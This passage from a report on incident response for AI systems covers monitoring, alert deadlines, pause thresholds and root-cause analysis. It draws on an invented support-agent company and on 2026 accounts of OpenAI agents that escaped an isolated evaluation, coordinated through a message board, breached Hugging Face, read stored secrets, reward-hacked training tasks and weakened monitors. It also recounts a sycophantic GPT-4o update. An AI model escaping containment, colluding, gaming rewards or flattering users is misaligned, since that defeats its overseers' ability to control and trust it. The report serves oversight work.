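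In March, OpenAI said that the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in custom or local set-ups. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found that around 10% of the traffic that was meant to be monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*. Both figures could be right, because they cover different months. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses the reviewers found. A company's estimate of its own coverage still needs checking, as does its estimate of recall.

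### The July replay and the September alert

Missing coverage was a bigger problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active on the evaluations where the incident began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

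OpenAI then expanded the system, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes in a post of 29 October. It works like the invented company's two checks, but with four layers:

- Activation probes screen the traffic. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible at the cost of false alarms, and it also passes on a random 5% of what they don't flag.
- A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
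- An investigating agent reconstructs the flagged cases and can read the agent's full history.
- For sensitive workloads, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

Internal Codex traffic and the most advanced models' reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) go straight to the language model without passing through the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

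The random 5% is a sensible precaution against faults that the probes weren't trained to find. At the invented company, about 500,000 randomly chosen conversations would go to the language model each month. If the first detector had missed a fault affecting 1,000 conversations, the sample would include about 50 of them. But if it had missed only ten disclosures, the sample would probably include none.

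OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July through it. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes such an early warning would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

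A replay like this overstates how well the detector works. OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of the incident, so the people doing the work knew what they needed to catch. The company uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors, and this one may well have influenced their settings. The replay was also run with the monitors switched on, but in July they were off. It gives no false-alarm rate, so a detector that raised an alert for every session would have passed, with a faster detection time. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared and that the post gives no detection rates. A fairer test would freeze the monitors, run them on incidents their builders had never seen, and count the false alarms over a month of ordinary traffic.

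An incident in September is better evidence because no one had scripted it. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models to strengthen containment. In August, the company was aiming for alerts within 30 minutes of activity reaching the monitors, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026).

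One success doesn't show how many incidents the monitors missed. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take long observation to detect. Detection may also be getting harder. OpenAI says that advanced models, including its GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals, and training a model against a monitor's signals can teach it to hide what the monitor is designed to detect.

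False alarms also limit how much of this speed OpenAI can use. According to Diario TI, they are the reason the company pages staff at any hour only for training runs of its most advanced models. Alerts from most other traffic page staff only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. If an evaluation like the one in July went wrong on a Friday evening, the monitors might well flag it within half an hour, but the alert could wait until Monday, and a 30-hour head start would be lost.

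## From alert to decision: severity, deadlines and authority to stop

A company can keep an alert from waiting all weekend by writing down in advance who may act on it and how soon. The procedure needs severity levels, a named owner and a deadline for each alert, rules for who can make which decisions, a default action if the deadline passes, and a rule for restarting after a stop.

### The parts of a decision procedure

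Severity levels keep a made-up discount from waking anyone at night and make sure that a spreading data leak does. The invented company's levels might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Owner | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent promises a discount that doesn't exist | Product manager | 5 working days | The head of operations takes over |
| Medium | One disclosure with a known, isolated cause | Duty manager | 4 hours | Software masks addresses in all replies |
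| High | A disclosure with an unknown cause | Duty manager, day or night | 30 minutes | Software switches off account lookup |

Severity here depends on both the harm so far and what could happen next. A single wrong address with an unknown cause ranks high because the same cause may still be exposing other customers.

The owner is one person, with a deputy for holidays. Knight Capital's 97 emails went to a group, where each reader could assume that somebody else was dealing with the problem. The owner has to make sure that someone decides what to do before the deadline, but doesn't have to solve the problem. The clock should start when the alert arrives, not when someone opens it, because otherwise an unread alert would never become late.

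Decision rights set out in writing who may pause, change or restore a system. It makes sense to give many people the right to pause and few the right to restore, because a mistaken pause means longer queues for a few hours, while a mistaken restart exposes customers to the fault again. The invented company might let any night-shift reviewer switch off account lookup, but only the head of operations switch it back on.

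When an organisation has no written default action, its default is nearly always to keep the system running. Suppose a reviewer confirms a disclosure at six on a Friday evening, just as the head of operations boards a long flight. If the lookup runs until nine on Monday morning, the company can expect about nine more disclosures. Under the written default for high severity, software switches the lookup off at half past six on Friday.

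The rule for restarting states what must be true before the system returns to service. A good condition is that engineers have asked the repaired system the original question, the check for mismatched accounts is working, and the head of operations has signed a note describing the remaining risk. The absence of alerts is a poor condition, because alerts stop whenever the system is off.

A decision to carry on should also be recorded, with a reason and an expiry time. "Continue until 18:00, and stop if the same tool raises a second alert" is a better entry than "No need to stop" because it commits people to looking again.

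### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI seems to have lacked several of these parts in the summer of 2026. That May, its agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant only to supply them with software packages. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access, according to *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did next, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or what it meant. The team apparently had no rule requiring it to turn what it saw into an alert with an owner and a deadline.

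On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The failure was in the decision, since detection and confirmation had worked. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but scanning a network may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. The staff also probably had no list of behaviours that must stop a run, since OpenAI was still developing one in August.

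The agents' activity grew until the server crashed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they knew of and brought up a rebuilt server within hours. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

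Engineers fixed the server quickly, but this only contained the problem, because the agents were as ready as before to pass notes and look for a way out. The leaders didn't grasp what the June finding about the message board meant, so when they judged the July alert, they had little reason to ask whether closing the known holes was enough.

Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

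The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. It concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

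Carrying out the stop took longer still. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work involving the family of research models had been shut down. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version. People with the authority to stop a system can still miss part of it if nobody has a complete list of where it is running.

OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it used the stronger "should have". Critics think the signs were plain at the time, because agents that were supposed to be isolated were messaging one another and reaching the internet. Anyone could have seen that this was serious without knowing about Hugging Face.

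The critics have the stronger argument about 27 June, when responders could see both the message board and the network route. Their case is weaker for 26 May, because it isn't clear how much the team saw or how many odd events it handled in a normal week. A chronology written after a breach also includes only the warnings connected to it, so we can't judge how unusual the May alert was without knowing how many similar alerts weren't followed by a breach. OpenAI doesn't give that number.

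### OpenAI's rules since August

OpenAI aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes, and now also sets out how staff should respond. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff, who may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required, which is stronger than the wording in OpenAI's report.

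Under the new rule, the on-call staff would have to justify letting the run continue, rather than justify stopping it as they would have had to on 27 June.

If staff meet both targets, at most about an hour passes between the warning sign and the pause. On 19 July, a 30-minute limit starting at the alert would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule would have applied only if someone had rated the alert severe enough. The alert came from a security tool, while OpenAI describes the rule in connection with the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Staff would also have had to work out quickly which runs to pause.

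Other parts of the procedure were unfinished when OpenAI described them in August. It was still developing:

- severity triggers, which define the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response at each level
- decision rights for pausing activity, isolating systems, telling affected parties and approving restoration
- software that ends an evaluation if the people paged don't respond within a short period
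- tools for halting every evaluation of a given type across the company

The triggers will cover attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a trigger would have required escalating the message board in May, even though the board hadn't yet harmed anyone.

OpenAI also plans thresholds for intervening during reinforcement learning. Depending on severity, it would contain the problem immediately or address it during the run or before the next one. Such thresholds suit problems that build up slowly. OpenAI later reviewed one training run behind the model that drove the breach and found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. Even if no single episode looked alarming, a limit on how often they occurred could have forced a decision. OpenAI's report doesn't give the threshold values, so it's hard to judge how strict they are.

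According to SecurityWeek, the monitoring standards are mandatory whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The main model in the July incident was comparable in scale to Sol, so the standards would probably have covered it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a substantial amount of extra computing for earlier warnings.

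### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose that switching off account lookup for a day costs the invented company $50,000, mostly in overtime for human staff. If the alert is real, the pause prevents $2 million of harm, because whatever exposed one customer could go on to expose thousands. Let *C* be the cost of the pause, *H* the harm it prevents if the alert is real, and *p* the probability that the alert is real. The company should pause if:

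*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H* = 50,000 / 2,000,000 = 2.5%

The company's two detection checks fall on either side of this threshold:

| Alert | Chance that it is real | Average harm prevented by a pause | Cost of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first check only | 0.9% | about $18,000 | $50,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 30% | $600,000 | $50,000 |

The calculation applies to each suspected fault rather than each alert, because several alerts may point to the same fault. The second check leaves 286 alerts a month, and pausing for each one would cost $14.3 million. A single pause may stop a fault that causes many of them.

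Cheaper actions have lower thresholds. If the first check runs before a reply goes out, software can hold that one reply until the second check finishes. Suppose the delay costs $1 in annoyance and a disclosure does $500 of harm to the neighbour. The threshold is then 1/500, or 0.2%, so even an alert from the first check justifies holding the reply. This is a good reason to let people switch off something smaller than the whole system.

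The formula leaves out how fast the harm builds up. If the $2 million accumulates evenly over 20 hours, a half-hour delay does $50,000 of harm when the alert is real. At a 30% chance that the alert is real, waiting for a reviewer's verdict costs $15,000 on average. Pausing at once wastes $50,000 in the other 70% of cases, or $35,000 on average, so it's better to review first. But if the whole $2 million could be lost within the half-hour, waiting costs $600,000 on average, and the pause has to come before the review.

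Review deadlines matter more as systems get faster. In July, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A half-hour review would have left time to intervene, but waiting until after a weekend would not. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned of agent failures that unfold faster than human responders can react. For such failures, a default response is useful only if software carries it out automatically.

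The threshold also helps explain why OpenAI wants a conclusive answer before an activity continues. If a responder is 90% sure that an alert is false, there is still a 10% chance that it is real. With the invented company's figures, that is four times the level at which a pause becomes worthwhile.

*H* is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If the pause prevented only $100,000 of harm, the threshold would rise to 50%, and even an alert that had passed both checks wouldn't justify pausing. A company can't know *H* exactly, but it can agree on a rough figure for each severity level in advance. Otherwise someone will have to invent one during the incident, under pressure to bring the system back.

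### False alarms and the default to stop

One objection to a default to stop is that it makes false alarms more disruptive. It also lets anyone who can set off an alarm stop the system. A manager blamed for needless pauses may start closing alerts as false a few minutes before the deadline, or ask engineers to make the detector less sensitive. These are predictions, but how nurses respond to hospital alarms makes them plausible.

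The objection is right for a weak detector. Only one in every 112 alerts from the invented company's first check is a real disclosure, so the company would spend $5.6 million on pauses to prevent $2 million of harm. For alerts that pass the second check, ten pauses cost $500,000 and prevent $6 million of harm, even though seven of them are unnecessary. The default should therefore apply only to alerts whose measured precision is above the threshold, and the company should measure precision again whenever the detector changes.

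The other risks also have partial remedies. Having another reviewer reread a random sample of the alerts closed as false makes it riskier to close them carelessly. To stop a malicious customer from switching off the lookup for everyone, an alert from one conversation could pause only that conversation until a second signal comes from elsewhere. Some systems shouldn't simply stop. If the agent answered calls for an emergency service, the default should be to hand the calls to people.

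Continuing after an alert is also a decision, and its downsides are easier to overlook. OpenAI's limits on round-the-clock paging mean its staff lose less sleep, but all three alerts in its account of the summer fell on weekends (27 June, 5 July and 19 July).

### A threshold for telling the police

People with authority can also consider a warning, decide promptly and still apply a threshold they later think was wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators identified a ChatGPT account that someone was misusing "in furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

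According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI had considered referring the account to the authorities. Its rule required the activity to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that the account's activity didn't. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the activity as a sign of real-world violence and urged leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders declined.

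The problem with the rule was probably the word "imminent", which describes when the harm will happen. The case for acting depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A credible threat of an attack eight months away could fail to meet the rule however strong the evidence was. People planning violence may also never mention a date to a chatbot.

Still, OpenAI had reasons for a demanding rule. The company told CityNews that it tries to avoid over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Unlike in the pause calculation, where the company bears the consequences of its own false alarms, false alarms here would harm innocent users, and that harm is hard to express in money.

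After the shooting, OpenAI said it would refer the account if it found it today. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that mental health and behavioural professionals now help with difficult cases, and that the revised criteria take more account of users who don't discuss the target, means or timing of planned violence. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out OpenAI's commitments.

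The new criteria would catch the case that caused the public outcry, but this is weak evidence that they are better. It would be more informative to know how many other accounts are referred to the police under them, and how many of those users turn out to be dangerous. It is also unclear whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings.

The ban was a containment measure, but the shooter evaded it with a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police announced the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. More details of the decision may emerge. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, but the company is challenging the order, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*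 (2026) reports.

### What three US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026, the US government published its own response to incidents like the one in July, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The document, by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

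The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls an operator has imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. It counts even if it affects no one outside. They define a near-miss as something that presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. By these definitions, the internet access around 26 May was probably already an incident, more than six weeks before the breach, although whether it was "significant" is debatable.

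Before anything goes wrong, operators should write a policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, and build the means to enforce it automatically. They should also establish severity scores, run drills and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the agencies list incident severity scores among the areas for future work, so a company still has to decide for itself which behaviour should set off a half-hour deadline.

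The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends an incident response that includes automatically shutting down the affected agents' activity and pausing similar agents. The pause matters because copies of one model may well respond to the same opportunity in the same way. In July, agents in separate evaluations reproduced one another's techniques.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. A monitor that stops reporting should therefore trigger its own deadline.

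The TechRadar piece, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices for concentrating on AI developers when about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. It also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by a malicious prompt, because they count as "instructed". Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the objection matters for companies that use agents. If a customer tricked the invented company's agent into revealing a neighbour's address, the agencies wouldn't count this as a control incident, but the harm to the neighbour would be the same. The company's own severity levels should cover both control incidents and actions caused by malicious prompts.

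The practices are most specific about restarting. The National Law Review lists what operators should do first:

- rebuild the system from versions they have verified
- patch or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work
- verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident
- document the decision to restart and the risk that remains

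Senior leaders also have to be satisfied with that risk before work resumes. OpenAI had done some of this by 7 July. It had rebuilt the server and reported the weakness to the software's developer. But its leaders couldn't have weighed the remaining risk properly, because they didn't understand that the agents had been working together.

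## Finding the cause and choosing the correction

A finding describes what went wrong but usually not why. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt its package server without understanding why agents had broken into it, and agents were back on the internet about two days later. To avoid this, a company has to find a fault's cause before it decides what to change.

### From a finding to a cause

Engineers start by making the failure happen again. For the invented agent that gave a woman her neighbour's address, they need a test copy of the system, the question and versions from the log, and two made-up customers who share a surname and postcode. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one attempt proves little. If the fault appears in a share *q* of attempts, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

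*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

A fault that appears in 1% of attempts takes about 300 attempts to reproduce. The disclosures occur once in 100,000 conversations in ordinary traffic, so reproducing one at that rate would take about 300,000 attempts. But few customers have a neighbour with the same surname, and recreating that circumstance should make the fault far more common.

The June records already pointed to version 4.2 of the lookup tool. In the test copy, engineers can check this by replacing one component at a time and asking the question 200 times with each combination. Suppose they get these results:

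| Model | Prompt | Lookup tool | Wrong account opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| M8 | P31 | 4.2 | 60 |
| M7 | P31 | 4.2 | 57 |
| M8 | P30 | 4.2 | 62 |
| M8 | P31 | 4.1 | 0 |

Going back to the older tool removes the fault. The older model and the older prompt make no real difference, since the count easily varies by five or ten by chance.

The cause won't always be a tool. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four processes: preparing data, building the model, running it to answer requests, and operating the application around it. It warns that deviations can emerge at any step. The same disclosure could have come from a database that had merged two customers' records, or from a server that sent one customer's stored reply to another. The framework is based on interviews and workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, so it's a reasonable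 checklist of places to look, but not a tested method of diagnosis.

Changing one component at a time can also mislead. If the tool and the prompt could each cause the fault on their own, replacing only one would leave the fault in place, so neither would appear to be the cause. Engineers can catch this by adding each change separately to the last good version, but that misses faults that occur only when two changes are combined. Testing every combination avoids both problems, but the number of combinations doubles with each change, from eight for three changes to 1,024 for ten.

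The engineers also need to ask why testing missed the fault. The product manager approved version 4.2 based on its test results. If the test database had 500 made-up customers and no two of them shared both a surname and a postcode, none of the tests could have exposed the fault. Adding customers who share both should help the tests catch the same flaw in the next tool, though it won't repair the search in this one.

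### Containment, correction and prevention

Each further "why" suggests a different change. The agent gave out the wrong address because the tool returned a neighbour's account, and switching off the surname search contains that problem. The search returned the wrong account because it didn't check who was asking, so the corrective action is to add that check. Nobody noticed the missing check because the company required only a product manager's approval for a tool that reads customer data. Requiring a privacy specialist's approval as well would help prevent similar faults, as would checking the refund and returns tools for the same mistake.

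An investigation that ends with "the engineer made a mistake" has stopped too early, because another engineer can make the same mistake next month. It can also go on too long and end with "the company was in a hurry", which may be true but is too general to act on. It is sensible to stop at a cause that somebody in the company can remove, and whose removal would have prevented the fault.

### Comparing the possible corrections

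The speeds below are rough and assume that the company controls its own system. A company that rents its model may not be able to retrain it or keep an old version running.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Everything the release changed | Easy | Loses the release's improvements and brings back older faults |
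| Change the prompt or tool permissions | Minutes to days | Every conversation that uses them | Easy | A prompt can alter unrelated replies; tighter permissions block some legitimate requests |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | Only what the filter recognises | Easy | Blocks some harmless replies and leaves the cause in place |
| Repair the training task or objective | Days to weeks, plus training | Models trained afterwards | Hard once training has finished | The model may find a way to exploit the new objective |
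| Retrain | Weeks to months | The model's behaviour everywhere | Easy only if the old model still exists | Can damage abilities that worked before |
| Withdraw the system | Minutes to days | Every user | Easy technically | Users lose the service and may turn to something worse |
| Change a release rule | Days to weeks | Future releases only | Easy | Delays good releases as well as bad ones |
| Change who must approve | Days to weeks | Future decisions only | Easy | Adds delay, and approval can become a formality |

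A problem often needs both a fast correction and a slow one. A filter or a rollback can protect customers this week while engineers repair the cause. A new release rule applies only to later versions, so it doesn't help anyone using the current one.

For the invented agent, repairing the lookup tool is much better than retraining the model. If retraining took six weeks and made the agent 90% less likely to open the wrong account, leaving the surname search on would lead to about 140 more disclosures in those six weeks and then about ten a month. Retraining might also make the agent so cautious that it refused to discuss customers' own orders. The tool repair took six days in August, and the tool can no longer return a neighbour's account, whatever query the model sends.

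Adding a line to the prompt, such as "never reveal another customer's address", would be quicker still, but the model can't follow that instruction if the tool doesn't show it whose account is open.

The repair has a drawback too, because a search limited to the logged-in customer's account can't find guest orders. The company could ask for the order number and email address instead, but that would be less convenient for customers who have lost their order confirmation.

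Limits that the company can state exactly, such as those based on who owns an account, belong in ordinary software. Software helps less with faults of judgement. If the agent is curt with bereaved customers, database permissions won't fix that, and the company may have to change the prompt or the model.

### A hundredfold drop with the same model

OpenAI has evidence of how much the software around a model can affect its behavior. After the Hugging Face breach, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, the hacking test from the July incident. It compared the simple prompts it uses for research models with a production system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before each task) and a production harness (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions).

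OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says the production set-up could cut this behaviour more than 100-fold. Another passage says it fell to less than 1% of the baseline in "preliminary experiments". One passage credits ChatGPT's harness and the other credits that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI tested one or both. The report doesn't give the baseline rate or the number of runs, and its phrase "can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

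Even so, a tenfold drop would be impressive for a change that requires no training. OpenAI also tried a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in recorded runs from the incident.

These measures did not change the model itself. With a simpler prompt, the model would presumably return to its old behaviour. OpenAI also deliberately runs capability tests without its production safeguards, to find out what a model can do without them. The fix is therefore strongest in customers' products and may be missing from the kind of test in which the breach began.

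A hundredfold drop may also be too small when a company runs many agents. Suppose 5% of runs compromise outside infrastructure and the production set-up reduces this to 0.05%. In 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one compromise is still 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The July runs weren't independent, because agents passed on what they found, so one success could help many others.

To find out where the tendency came from, OpenAI looked at the test and the model's training. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of the 198 may be impossible. Agents also became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so it is hard to separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of time.

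Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. A prompt can discourage a model from cheating, but the next model will also learn to cheat unless someone fixes the tasks or the rewards.

After the breach, OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment where the agents ran, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. For future models, it plans training rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour, and it wants models to be more honest about their failures. Withdrawing the model was quick but dealt only with that model, whereas the slower training changes could correct the tendency towards unsafe behaviour.

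### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI had already changed its release rules after an earlier and very different failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

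OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

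The numbers were good, but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The Decoder, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that a version labelled "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often. According to the report, the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI, however, says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style.

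These accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague, while The Decoder's version is second-hand. The choice of correction depends on which account is accurate. If nobody recognised the fault, OpenAI needed a better test. If testers identified it and managers overruled them, the company needed to change who could stop a launch, because managers might have overruled the results of a better test too.

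OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company had tested changes separately, which can miss a fault that appears only when several are combined.

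The A/B test was also badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures in such tests, so training and testing both favoured a model that pleased people. Adding more users to the test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

By Sunday 27 April, it was clear something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the older version back before paying users did.

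The rollback removed the update, but the restored version was also somewhat sycophantic, according to The Decoder's account of the investigation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

OpenAI then announced new launch rules:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
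- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will go first to users who volunteer to try them.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

This is the clearest case so far of a finding that changed how a company governs its releases. The fault was in one update, but the new rules apply to all later ones. OpenAI did the review itself, so it wasn't an independent audit, but it had a stated criterion because the company's published Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI announced that it will explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, but didn't say who gives that approval or whether the expert testers can veto a release. If the New York Times is right about what happened, that is the most important detail.

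OpenAI could have treated the testers' unease as an alert and investigated before deciding whether to launch. Blocking the launch because a few people had a bad feeling may seem excessive, since testers will sometimes be wrong and delaying good updates does harm too. To investigate, testers could, for example, write 200 questions in which the user is plainly mistaken, then count how often each version agrees with the user. If the old model agreed 30 times and the new one 90 times, managers would have a number to weigh against the A/B results, probably within a day or two.

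### Changing what an algorithm predicts

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes another error caused by a misleading measure. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. It predicted each patient's cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Removing race from the inputs couldn't have fixed the problem, because the algorithm didn't use it.

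The researchers isolated the cause by training several predictors on the same inputs from one large academic hospital's records and varying only what each one predicted. When the target was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When the target was the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. Predicting chronic conditions was less effective for finding expensive patients, as the top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

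Human review had corrected very little of the bias. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. The researchers estimated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Adding an approver may therefore achieve little if that person relies on the same flawed score.

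The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the existing sample, inputs and training process, so the improvement came from the target.

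This test on existing records showed that the new scores matched patients' illnesses more fairly, but not that more Black patients received care or that their health improved. The researchers said they hoped to include the change in a future version of the algorithm, and were working with the manufacturer without pay.

The manufacturer was Optum, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", even though its own analysis had produced the same results. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. It is unclear whether Optum ever used the new target.

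## Retraining a model on what the logs show

Retraining means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. It is slow, and for the invented company's disclosures it was a worse choice than repairing the lookup tool. But some faults depend on judgements that ordinary software can't make. Suppose the company had to let customers ask about orders on a relative's account, because many people order for their elderly parents. The agent would then have to open accounts that don't belong to the person asking, and judge how much to reveal. No access rule could reliably distinguish a daughter helping her parent from a prying neighbour, so if the agent got this wrong 100 times a month, the company might have to retrain the model.

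### Turning incidents into training data

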